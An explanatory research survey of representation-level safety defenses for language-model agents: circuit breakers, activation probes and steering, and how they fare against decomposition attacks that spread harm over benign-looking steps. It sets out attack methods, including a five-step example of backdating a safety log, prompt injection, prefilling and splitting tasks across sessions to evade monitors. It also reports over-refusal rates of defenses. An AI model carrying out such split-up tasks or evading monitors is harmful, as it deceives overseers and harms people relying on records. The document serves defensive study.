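# Representation-level harm defenses and harms spread across an agent's steps

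## How these defenses work and what it means for harm to be spread across steps

Representation-level defenses are safeguards for large language models that work on the numbers a model computes internally, not only on its input and output text. Researchers built most of them to stop chatbots from answering openly harmful requests. Language models now also run as agents, which edit files, query databases and send emails for a user. An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, and a defense built from examples of openly harmful text may not respond to such a series.

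### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The program around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message, and converts it into tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The model produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a message for the user. When the user writes again, the next prompt includes all the earlier messages, calls and results, unless they have grown so long that the harness has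 replaced them with a shorter version.

A turn is one user message and everything the agent does before it replies. A step is one pass through the agent's loop, so a turn can contain many steps.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, describe the cycle in symbols. The initial context, c₀, contains the task and the standing instructions. At step t the model produces an action aₜ from the context cₜ₋₁, the environment returns an observation oₜ, and the new context is cₜ = (cₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ). The trajectory is the task followed by all the actions and observations in order. Because every action enters the context of all later ones, Luo and colleagues argue that nobody can judge an agent's safety from one action alone. In their example, an agent creates an empty script file, which is harmless by itself, but a later step writes harmful code into the file and sets it to run automatically.

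### Activations and three ways of using them

As a model processes a token, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer. Each activation depends on the token and everything before it in the context, so the activations just before an agent acts can carry information about every earlier message, tool call and result. Only experiments can show whether they carry it in a form that a defense can use.

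Some defenses change a model's activations through further training. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind. The training pushes the activations on harmful content away from their original values, so that harmful output breaks down, and uses a second set of harmless examples to preserve ordinary behavior. The defense is then built into the model's weights and doesn't need a separate detector to flag harmful content.

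A probe reads a model's activations without changing the model. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes an activation x and computes a score σ(w·x + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on activations labeled "harmful" or "harmless", then choose a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. Probes cost little to run because they reuse activations the model has already computed. The usual alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that a text monitor can double the cost of running the service if it is about as capable as the first model. The paper's best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as text monitors did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and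 Google has put such probes into its public Gemini service. A probe can also score every token as the model writes, so it can trigger an alarm in the middle of a response.

Steering shifts the activations while the model runs. A common method, used in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), computes a safety direction by subtracting the average activation over a set of harmless instructions from the average over a set of harmful ones. Adding a multiple of this direction at every token makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes the model more likely to comply. Constant steering towards refusal would also disrupt harmless tasks, so several methods steer only when the activations look harmful; *ALTSTEER* (2026) lists four variants. Luo and colleagues do this for agents that operate a computer through typed commands. Their probe checks each step, and when it fires,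 they shift ten of the numbers in one layer's activations before the agent issues its next command. If a step looks harmless and the probe doesn't fire, the steering never starts.

### Harm that no single request achieves

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a decomposition attack as follows. A user has a harmful goal H and splits it into a sequence of requests q₁, …, qₖ. Two conditions hold:

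- the requests q₁ to qₖ together achieve H;
- no single request qᵢ achieves H.

An invented office example shows how mild the pieces can be. A company had to inspect its fire extinguishers by the end of March and did so in May. An employee wants the safety log to show March, and gives an office agent five requests:

1. Copy the safety log into a working sheet and put all dates into one format.
2. Add a column for corrected dates, which overrides the original date wherever someone fills it in.
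3. Enter 28 March in that column for the extinguisher inspection.
4. Save the working sheet over the log, keeping only the final dates.
5. Delete the old copies from the folder.

Office workers do each of these things for honest reasons, but after the fifth step the company has a false record and nothing to check it against.

Two benchmarks cover this sort of case. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) tests agents in small workspaces on the grounds that offices often keep their safety controls as editable files and records. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav present *DecompBench*, a set of 253 harmful agent tasks that divide naturally into parts. Tampering with audits and evidence is the largest category, at about a quarter of the tasks. They observe that a filter readily refuses an instruction to insert a backdated row into an audit log, although neither the operation (inserting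 rows) nor the values would justify a refusal separately. The harm comes from combining the two, and decomposing the task puts them in separate steps.

The formal definition concerns only what a request achieves, so a request can fall short of H and still be openly harmful. In one trajectory from Pramod and colleagues, the agent drafts an email to trick people out of their passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and commits to the final goal, mailing out stolen data, only at message 67. No single request achieves the theft, but a defense that wasn't designed for agents could well flag the fraudulent email. Kothamasu and colleagues set a stricter condition, that each part is benign in isolation. They ran three safety classifiers on each part separately, and the classifiers labelled about 97% of the parts benign. A good result on a decomposition benchmark means much more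 when the benchmark meets this stricter condition.

The idea of spreading harm across steps is older than tool-using agents. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposed decomposition attacks for question answering, where an attacker asks innocuous sub-questions and combines the answers. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) describes an attacker who has a weak model devise harmless tasks related to a harmful one, gets a stronger model to solve them, and gives the solutions to the weak model as a guide. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model out of its safety training), because no single request contains anything to refuse.

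Criminal or state attackers have since used decomposition. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty organizations and got into a few. They split the operation into small tasks and withheld the full context from the model. They also told it that it worked for a legitimate security firm, so the case does not show how much decomposition alone contributed.

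### Where the pieces sit

How much evidence a defense can use depends on where the pieces of the harm are. In the office example, all five requests are in one conversation, and each brings the false record nearer. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations made by rewriting 365 harmful tasks for tool-using agents as sequences of two to seven turns. The rewriting raised the share of harmful tasks that agents completed by an average of 16 percentage points. Only about 30% of the rewritten tasks are strictly decompositions. In the others, the harmful task stays whole and the conversation reaches it indirectly, such as by giving a harmful command an innocent name and calling it by that name later.

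In other runs, everything is harmless except one or two instructions. In *ASEval*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2026) generate harmless multi-turn sessions and then plant adversarial content in them, either in the user's messages or in material that the agent reads. Adversarial content in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, is a prompt injection, and the user may be its victim. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, tested one defense on both ASEval and MT-AgentRisk. Every turn advances the harm in MT-AgentRisk, but in their ASEval runs an average of only 1.8 out of 6.7 segments do (a segment is a user message or a tool result), so a defense has to detect any signal of harm among a larger amount of ordinary work.

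A monitor that detects decomposition attacks can fail on prompt injections. Pramod and colleagues ran a text monitor that judged the combined intent of all the tasks in a conversation. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless runs and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.96 on decomposition attacks and 0.52 on prompt injections.

An attacker can also send the pieces to separate sessions that share no history. Kothamasu and colleagues design their parts so that they need not run in the same conversation, and note that an attacker might spread them over several accounts or even several models. In the office example, one session would tidy the log, another would fill in the column and a third would delete the old copies. Each session's context would then hold only one piece. Because activations depend only on what is in the context, a defense that reads them cannot recover the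 other pieces, except for anything earlier sessions left in files that the agent opens.

### Scores, false alarms and successful attacks

Suppose a probe gives each of nine runs one score. Four runs are harmful and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Five are harmless and score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Pairing each harmful run with each harmless one gives 20 pairs, and the harmful run has the higher score in 17 of them. The AUROC is therefore 17/20, or 0.85, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks runs without using a threshold, which an operator still has to choose.

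| Alarm when the score exceeds | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The AUROC is the same in every row, but the balance between misses and false alarms changes with the threshold. False alarms matter a lot because misuse is rare. If a service handles 100,000 harmless runs and 20 harmful ones a day, a threshold of 0.50 would produce about 20,000 false alarms and catch 15 harmful runs. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms a day.

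A false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted by step or by trajectory (the whole run). One false alarm in a harmless run of fifty steps is a 2% rate by step, but by trajectory the whole run counts as flagged, so a low per-step rate can add up over a long run. Published figures sometimes mix units. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that its probe detects 93.1% of harmful chunks (single requests, actions or explanations) when the threshold is set to flag at most 5% of benign traces (whole recorded runs).

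The attack success rate measures the outcome of an attack rather than whether an alarm was raised. This makes it the natural measure for circuit breakers and steering, which aim to change what the model does. Its definition varies even between papers that use the same benchmark, MT-AgentRisk. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent completes the harmful task, while Wang and colleagues do so when the agent's final response is not a refusal. Suppose that in ten attacks the agent completes six tasks, refuses three, and tries the last but runs into a technical error. The attack success rate is 60% by the first definition and 70% by the second, provided that the agent's closing message about the error is not a refusal.

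### Three questions about transfer

Experiments on representation-level defenses for agents can look alike and still answer different questions:

- Does a content-trained defense, one fitted only on single requests or answers that are openly harmful and on harmless ones for contrast, fire on harm that an agent does over many steps?
- Does the same method work after researchers retrain it on labelled recordings of agents at work?
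- Does the result hold at a false-positive rate that an operator could accept?

A defense trained on harmful content may not transfer unchanged to agents. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* argues that current safety training detects harm only in the immediate prompt, and Li and colleagues similarly argue that it concentrates on harmful text and neglects risky tool operations. Both points are about how models learn to refuse, so they bear only indirectly on activations. Kramár and colleagues found more direct evidence. Their probes generalized poorly from short training prompts to long prompts, even though the kind of misuse stayed the same. An agent's context is long, and much of it is tool output that doesn't resemble a user's request.

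If a content-trained probe does fire on agent runs, it may be responding to an openly harmful passage somewhere in the run, like the fraudulent email above. It would then miss harm in runs without such passages, so its firing doesn't show what retraining would achieve. To catch the falsified safety log, the probe would have to learn how an ordinary edit fits with the edits before it. A probe trained on recordings of agents could also learn shortcuts. Luo and colleagues included in their data harmless steps that imitate the form of malicious commands, because the probe might otherwise have memorized what such commands look like.

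Alfano and colleagues trained on more than a million labelled chunks of agent traces. A good result from that much data shows that a probe can find the information in the activations when it has such examples to learn from, but it gives operators little reason to trust a probe trained only on harmful questions.

Finally, a monitor that ranks trajectories well is not guaranteed to be a usable alarm. Two of the text monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested on decomposition attacks had almost the same AUROC, 0.90 and 0.91. But when each was allowed to flag at most 10% of benign trajectories, one caught 78% of the harmful trajectories and the other caught 94%. Even a 10% false-positive rate is high, since it would interrupt 10,000 harmless runs a day on the imaginary service above.

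## Circuit breakers: from harmful text to harmful function calls

Developers usually make a chatbot safer by training it to refuse harmful requests. Attackers then find a prompt that gets past the refusal, and even if developers train against that prompt, the next one often works. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed circuit breakers as a way out of this cycle. They argue that the internal state behind a harmful answer doesn't depend on which attack produced it. If training makes that state unusable, developers only have to cover the kinds of output the model should never produce, rather than anticipate every attack.

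The argument assumes there is a harmful output to cover, such as an email that tricks someone out of a password. A command to delete old copies of a safety log counts as one only if the model's activations connect it to the false entry from a few steps earlier.

### How representation rerouting works

Zou and colleagues' method, representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. For the circuit-breaker set, which contains harmful examples, they had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, then removed any that closely resembled their test questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models they wanted to protect, already refuses most such requests. For this model they added harmful answers without the requests, so that training would also reach the model's internal states after it fails to refuse. This addition cut the average attack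 success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%.

The retain set preserves the model's ordinary behavior. It consists of everyday conversations and harmless questions that models tend to refuse by mistake. For Llama-3, it also includes proper refusals of harmful requests.

Training compares two versions of the model, the frozen original and a copy that changes. Both process the same text. Call the original's activation h and the copy's activation h′. On a harmful example, the rerouting loss is

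max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖).

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training reduces the loss by turning h′ away from h until they are at right angles. Because of the maximum with zero, turning h′ further doesn't lower the loss. For an activation of only two numbers, h = (3, 4), the cosine is 24/25 and the loss is 0.96 if h′ is (4, 3). If h′ is (4, −3), the cosine and the loss are both 0.

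On a harmless example, the retain loss is ‖h − h′‖, the distance between the two activations. It is zero only if the activation hasn't changed at all. At step t of T, training minimizes the weighted sum

α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss.

Training starts with nearly all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally. Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps with 16 examples per step, and set the constant α to 10 for Llama-3 and 5 for Mistral-7B. They applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, to both the user's words and the model's. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only small matrices added to layers 0 to 20. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

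The rerouting loss pushes activations away from a specified direction but doesn't give them a target direction. Zou and colleagues also tried random targets. Training towards one fixed random direction failed to converge on Llama-3. Using a new random direction at each step worked, but left the average attack success rate at 9.7%.

To see the defense operate, the researchers gave Llama-3 the opening words of a harmful answer and compared its activations with and without circuit breakers. From layer 10 onwards, the cosine similarity between the two dropped sharply while the model was still reading those words. In a similar test on Mistral-7B with a key word disguised, the circuit breakers took effect later, after the model had begun a harmful answer, and its output then became meaningless.

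The retain loss matters for harm spread across steps because the requests in a well-made decomposition attack look like the ordinary work that the retain set represents. The training objective does nothing to trigger the circuit breaker on such requests and, if anything, penalizes changes to their activations.

### Results on harmful text

Zou and colleagues tested both models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, under nine kinds of attack and with no attack. They counted an attack as successful if a classifier labeled the answer harmful, and they checked the labels by hand. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

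| Condition | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with rerouting | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Text found by automated search (GCG) | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prompts refined by a second model (PAIR) | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Attacker alters the input vectors directly | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
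| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

A version of Mistral-7B that other researchers had trained against GCG did slightly better on GCG, at 7.8%, but averaged 31.7% over the ten conditions. Rerouting also reduced ability only slightly. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, which tests how well a chatbot follows instructions, fell from 8.05 to 8.00.

These results support, with some reservations, the claim that developers need not anticipate each attack. The training data contained none of the attacks, but Zou and colleagues chose their settings using attack examples from HarmBench's validation set. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an outside evaluation, notes that the attacks in the original tests were all designed to force particular words into the answer. It found the protected model moderately vulnerable when the forced words were different. Zou and colleagues limit their claim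 to single-turn conversations, and attackers have since beaten circuit breakers by approaching the harm gradually over several turns.

How often the defense disrupts harmless requests depends heavily on the kind of request. On 500 ordinary requests from real chatbot users, rerouting raised Llama-3's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%, counting garbled answers as refusals. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports a rise from 4% to 38.5% on or-bench-80k, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The first result better reflects everyday traffic, but a security analyst or a fraud investigator might experience something closer to the second.

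Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same data as an alternative to rerouting. A probe scored every token of the answer, and generation stopped if any score crossed a threshold. They set the threshold so that the probes disrupted about as many ordinary requests as rerouting did. Across five test conditions, the attack success rate on Llama-3 averaged 32.6% without a defense, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network probe and 3.1% with rerouting. The attacks didn't target the probes, so an attacker who knew about them might do better.

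### Training on one kind of harm and testing on another

If developers only have to cover the kinds of harmful output, they need to know how broad that coverage must be. Zou and colleagues split their harmful training data into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. The table shows Llama-3's attack success rates in percent, averaged over six attack conditions.

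| Trained on | General harm | Misinformation | Illegal activities | Harassment | Cybercrime | Chemical/biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 1.9 | 15.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 20.6 |
| Misinformation | 23.1 | 0.6 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 20.3 | 41.3 |
| Illegal activities | 15.3 | 25.5 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 15.1 | 33.9 |
| Harassment | 20.8 | 12.4 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 43.2 |
| Cybercrime | 47.2 | 80.1 | 28.0 | 36.3 | 4.4 | 51.2 |
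| Chemical/biological | 32.9 | 73.3 | 36.0 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 1.6 |

Every model did well on the category it was trained on, but results on other categories varied widely. The model trained only on cybercrime allowed 4.4% of cybercrime attacks but 80.1% of misinformation attacks. Training on the broad "general harm" category gave the best protection against other categories, allowing no more than 20.6% of attacks in any of them.

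The paper gives no rates by category for the original Llama-3, so it's unclear exactly how much protection each model gained outside its own category. Across all categories, the success rates of these kinds of attack on the original average roughly 43%, so cybercrime training may have done little or nothing against misinformation. Mistral-7B generalized much better. Its cybercrime model allowed only 9.4% of misinformation attacks, and its worst result for any pair of categories was 41.4%. The paper doesn't explain why the two models differ.

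In all these tests, the training examples and test requests were openly harmful and differed only in subject. A task divided across steps differs more from the training examples, since a single step may contain nothing harmful. The Llama-3 results are a reason not to assume that a circuit breaker works on cases unlike its training examples.

### The function-call experiment

Zou and colleagues then applied rerouting to tool use. To call a tool, the model writes a function call in a fixed format, naming a function, such as one that sends an email, and filling in the recipient and the message.

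The researchers first extended the training data. They took function descriptions from a public collection of function-calling examples and had a language model write harmful requests that would use those functions. GPT-3.5-turbo then carried out the requests to produce the matching function calls. The researchers added these examples to the circuit-breaker set and the original harmless collection to the retain set, keeping the text examples from the earlier experiment in both. As before, they removed training examples that resembled the test requests.

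The test had 100 requests for harmful actions, including cybercrime, disinformation, fraud and harassment, each with descriptions of the available functions. In the published example, the user asks for an email telling a woman that she has won ten million dollars in a lottery, and wants it to be especially believable so that she might be tricked into replying. The function is an ordinary one for sending email, and the harm is obvious from the request.

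Llama-3-8B-Instruct received these requests under two conditions. In the direct condition, it could respond with or without a function call. In the forced condition, its response had to begin with a function's name, a setting that several commercial providers offer. This resembles the attack in which someone writes the start of the model's answer. GPT-4-turbo judged whether the model had complied, because the HarmBench classifier hadn't been trained on function calls. The experiment compared the rerouted model with the original, and with the original plus a prompt telling it to avoid harm.

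| Measure | Original | With safety prompt | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied, direct request | 58% | 29% | 8% |
| Complied, forced call | 82% | 78% | 14% |
| Berkeley function-calling score | 74.8 | 72.0 | 76.0 |

The safety prompt halved compliance when the model could decline, but made almost no difference when the call was forced. Rerouting worked in both conditions, as expected, because it doesn't rely on the model choosing to refuse. With 100 requests, the gap between 14% and 82% is too large to be chance, though the gap between 8% and 14% could be. Rerouting didn't damage the model's ability to produce correct calls for ordinary requests, which the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard measures (last row).

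### What the experiment tested

The result shows that circuit breakers can stop harmful function calls when the training data include such calls. The defense was still content-trained, since each added example was a single harmful request with its output. The paper reports no results on the 100 requests for a circuit breaker trained on text alone. Protection was uneven even between categories of text, so it can't be assumed that such a model would have stopped any of the calls.

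The experiment also did not involve harm spread across steps. Each test case was a single request with an openly stated purpose, and the experiment measured whether the model complied. The model did not have to work through a long series of tool results. The 8% and 14% figures are therefore weak evidence about the falsified safety log, where an agent would receive five office chores.

The training examples weren't recordings of agents at work either, so the experiment doesn't show what rerouting could achieve if trained on such recordings. That training would be difficult because a developer would have to put harmful trajectories in the circuit-breaker set even though most of their steps also occur in harmless ones. If the rerouting loss applied to every token, it would change activations on ordinary file edits, while the retain loss would preserve activations on very similar edits. The model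 could satisfy both losses only if its activations on these edits already differed according to what came before.

The Berkeley score suggests that the model can still make function calls well, but it doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. The paper gives no refusal rate for harmless function-call requests, including those that resemble harmful ones. The 6.2% refusal rate on ordinary chat is per request, and an agent run may contain many requests. If each of ten requests in a harmless run had an independent 6.2% chance of refusal, about 47% of such runs would include at least one refusal, compared with about 20% at the original model's 2.2% rate. Requests within a real run aren't independent, so these figures are only rough illustrations, but a refusal rate that is tolerable in a chatbot could make a long agent task unreliable.

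### The same request in conversation and with tools

Later work on models without circuit breakers gives some indication of whether training on text could carry over to tool use. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters the same requests in conversation and with tools. The requests came from *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of openly malicious agent tasks.

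For each setting, the researchers computed a safety direction from the activations just before the model's first word. The direction computed from conversations separated harmful from harmless tool requests with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, depending on the model, compared with 0.81 to 0.95 on conversations. Most of the information about harm was therefore still readable from the activations when the request came with tools.

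Yet all eight models refused harmful requests less often with tools than in conversation. The drop ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points and was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 94% of the requests in conversation and under 10% when told to act. Part of the drop appeared even when the models could see the tools but were told to answer in prose. Some of the gap may come from measuring compliance differently, with a check for the relevant tool call in the tool setting and a judge model in conversation.

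Rodríguez and colleagues also compared requests whose activations scored similarly on the safety direction. With tools, models began refusing only at a higher score, and the difference between the settings was concentrated among the requests that scored as least harmful. The steps of a divided task would presumably score even lower, so a model's trained refusals are likely to be weakest against attacks that split a harmful task into steps.

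Circuit breakers reroute activations directly, so they could work even when a model represents a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it. This is a reason to expect some transfer from harmful text to openly harmful tool requests. But the directions for the two settings differed considerably, with a cosine similarity between 0.22 and 0.71, whereas two halves of the data from a single setting gave at least 0.94. Rodríguez and colleagues measured this at the deepest layer they examined and found that the directions diverge gradually with depth, so rerouting at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3's 32 might be less affected. Only a test of a text-trained circuit breaker on tool requests would show whether it is.

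### Agent tests since 2024

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a rerouted model on multi-step agent tasks, though suitable benchmarks exist. *AgentHarm* runs a simple agent loop, and its main evaluation included Llama-3.1 models of three sizes. Running a circuit-broken model on it would show whether the protection lasts through a series of calls when the goal is openly harmful. *DecompBench* would be a harder test because its parts look benign separately. A useful study would compare a model rerouted on text alone with one also rerouted on function calls, and count how often each breaks down in harmless runs of the same length.

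Some newer defenses for agents are described in similar terms but work differently. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) tested nine models against four kinds of prompt injection and recommends representation engineering, the family of methods that circuit breakers came from. Its defense uses activations to detect malicious intent when the agent gives a tool its input, but does not reroute them as circuit breakers do.

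*PROACT-Agent* (2026) uses a separate guard model as its circuit breaker. After each tool result, the guard checks the interaction so far and ends the run if it classifies the interaction as unsafe. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, ending the run did not undo what the agent's tools had already done. Rerouting would not undo earlier actions either. If a circuit breaker garbled the agent's output at the fifth step of the safety-log example, the old copies would survive, but the false date would already be in the log.

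## What a probe trained on harmful requests responds to

Researchers fit a content-trained probe on two groups of requests that differ in several ways. The harmful requests concern subjects such as malware, weapons and fraud, use the vocabulary of those subjects, and ask for help hurting someone. The harmless ones usually concern other subjects. A probe could separate the groups by topic, alarming words or purpose, and any of these would give a high score on more requests of the same kind.

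*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) includes two requests about an employer's money. One user wants to embezzle it without getting caught, and the other wants to handle it honestly and keep clean records. A probe that responds to topic would score the two requests about equally. It would also miss the request in the safety-log example to enter 28 March in a column, which has a harmful purpose but no alarming topic or words.

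### Evidence for a general harm signal

Llorente-Saguer's *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) provides the best evidence that a probe can detect harm in general. The study covers 12 open-weight models from four families, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each family includes a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" version with its tendency to refuse removed.

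For each model, Llorente-Saguer recorded the activations at one layer for 100 harmful instructions from the standard AdvBench collection and 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca. Each request's activations were reduced to a single vector by taking the maximum of each entry across all tokens. The safety direction started as the difference between the two groups' average vectors, and an optimizer then adjusted it so that harmful requests scored higher than harmless ones as often as possible.

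Averaged over the 12 models, this direction separated new requests with an AUROC of 0.982. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless requests, it caught 79.7% of harmful ones. It also worked on collections not used to fit it. With Alpaca as the harmless group, the AUROC was 0.961 for HarmBench and 0.962 for JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. With harmless XSTest prompts, which resemble harmful ones, it was slightly higher, at 0.979 and 0.975. A typical XSTest prompt is a question about how to kill a Python process, so a probe that only detected violent words should have done badly.

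The abliterated models scored within 0.003 of the models they were made from, so the probe wasn't simply detecting that a model was about to refuse. This is encouraging for using the probe on agents, because models tend to refuse less when they have tools.

These results could still reflect shortcuts. Every AdvBench request ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca request does, so a classifier that used only the final punctuation separated the raw data with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting, but topic and phrasing are much harder to remove.

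The study also complicates the idea of a single harm signal. On the four instruction-following models, Llorente-Saguer extracted a second direction from the last token of the formatted prompt, just before the model replies. It was about 73° away from the direction based on the highest values (a cosine similarity of about 0.3). Each direction still worked on activations extracted the other way, with mean AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.94.

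Several directions can separate harmful requests from harmless ones because the two groups can differ in many ways at once. If harmful requests cluster around (1, 1) and harmless ones around (0, 0), the horizontal and vertical axes each separate them, although the axes are at right angles. Llorente-Saguer concludes that probing finds a direction that works for one way of extracting activations, but doesn't isolate the feature the model uses. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a direction tracks topic, words or purpose. Since very different directions can separate the same groups, the low cosine similarities that Rodríguez and colleagues found between conversation and tool directions are only weak evidence against transfer.

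A direction can also become much less effective when the model changes. In the Gemma-3 family, a direction fitted on the base model had an AUROC of 0.922 on the instruction-following version, but it caught only 17.5% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate. A direction fitted on the instruction-following version caught 75.1% at the same rate.

All these tests used single requests in English. Llorente-Saguer lists conversations that escalate over several turns among the cases that remain untested.

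### Phrasing and vocabulary

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes mostly learn surface patterns. They trained probes on the activation at the last token of a request, and the probes classified over 98% of similar test requests correctly. But classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well, mostly scoring above 95%.

In another experiment, the researchers used a language model to replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions, depending on the model and the data. After the researchers had the harmless versions from two of the datasets reworded in a different style, the probes flagged 0% to 17% of them, so phrasing had caused most of the false positives. But some of the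 substitutions were odd (the instructions suggested turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes"), and a probe may misclassify odd sentences for other reasons.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also found much worse transfer than Llorente-Saguer did. Probes trained on Alpaca and a set of harmful questions detected at most 15.2% of AdvBench's harmful instructions. The training data may explain part of this, because if the harmful examples are questions and the harmless ones are mostly instructions, a probe can learn to treat instructions as harmless. The studies also used different measures, and a shift in all the scores can ruin accuracy without affecting AUROC. When the researchers asked three of the models whether requests were harmful, the models recognized at least 96.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, so the probes were missing information that the models had.

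### Pairs of requests on the same topic

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) separates topic from purpose more directly. Schwarz built probes for five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, closely following Llorente-Saguer's simpler recipe. Each probe was the difference between the average activations for 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca requests, using the highest value of each activation entry across a request's tokens. Schwarz set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of another 100 harmful requests exceeded.

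The main test used 70 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair have the same topic and a similar form, but one asks for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work. Schwarz withholds the pairs because some contain sensitive instructions, but gives malware as an example of the contrast. Someone might analyze it during an authorized investigation or adapt it for an attack. The table compares the results with those of a broad test, which took its harmful requests from AdvBench and its harmless ones from XSTest.

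| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
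| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

With the same thresholds, the probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts but 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the pairs. A low false-positive rate on XSTest therefore doesn't mean a probe will rarely flag legitimate work on dangerous subjects.

Yet the probes gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of the pairs. Four invented scores show how a probe can rank pairs well and still be a poor alarm:

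| Topic | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Bookkeeping | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The harmful request scores higher in each pair, but the harmless malware request scores above the harmful bookkeeping request. A threshold of 0.4 flags both harmful requests but also the malware analyst's harmless one. A threshold of 0.8 doesn't flag the analyst's request, but it misses the embezzler's. The AUROC is 0.75 because it also compares requests across topics, and the harmful request scores higher in only three of the four comparisons. Scores like these would arise if a dangerous topic added 0.4 to the score and a harmful purpose added only 0.2.

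At either threshold, the average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and harmless requests flagged) is 25%, and no other threshold does better. Schwarz's probes still had an average error of 23% to 33% when Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and applied them to the others. Three other kinds of classifier, trained on the same activations and used at their own thresholds, flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests in the pairs but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

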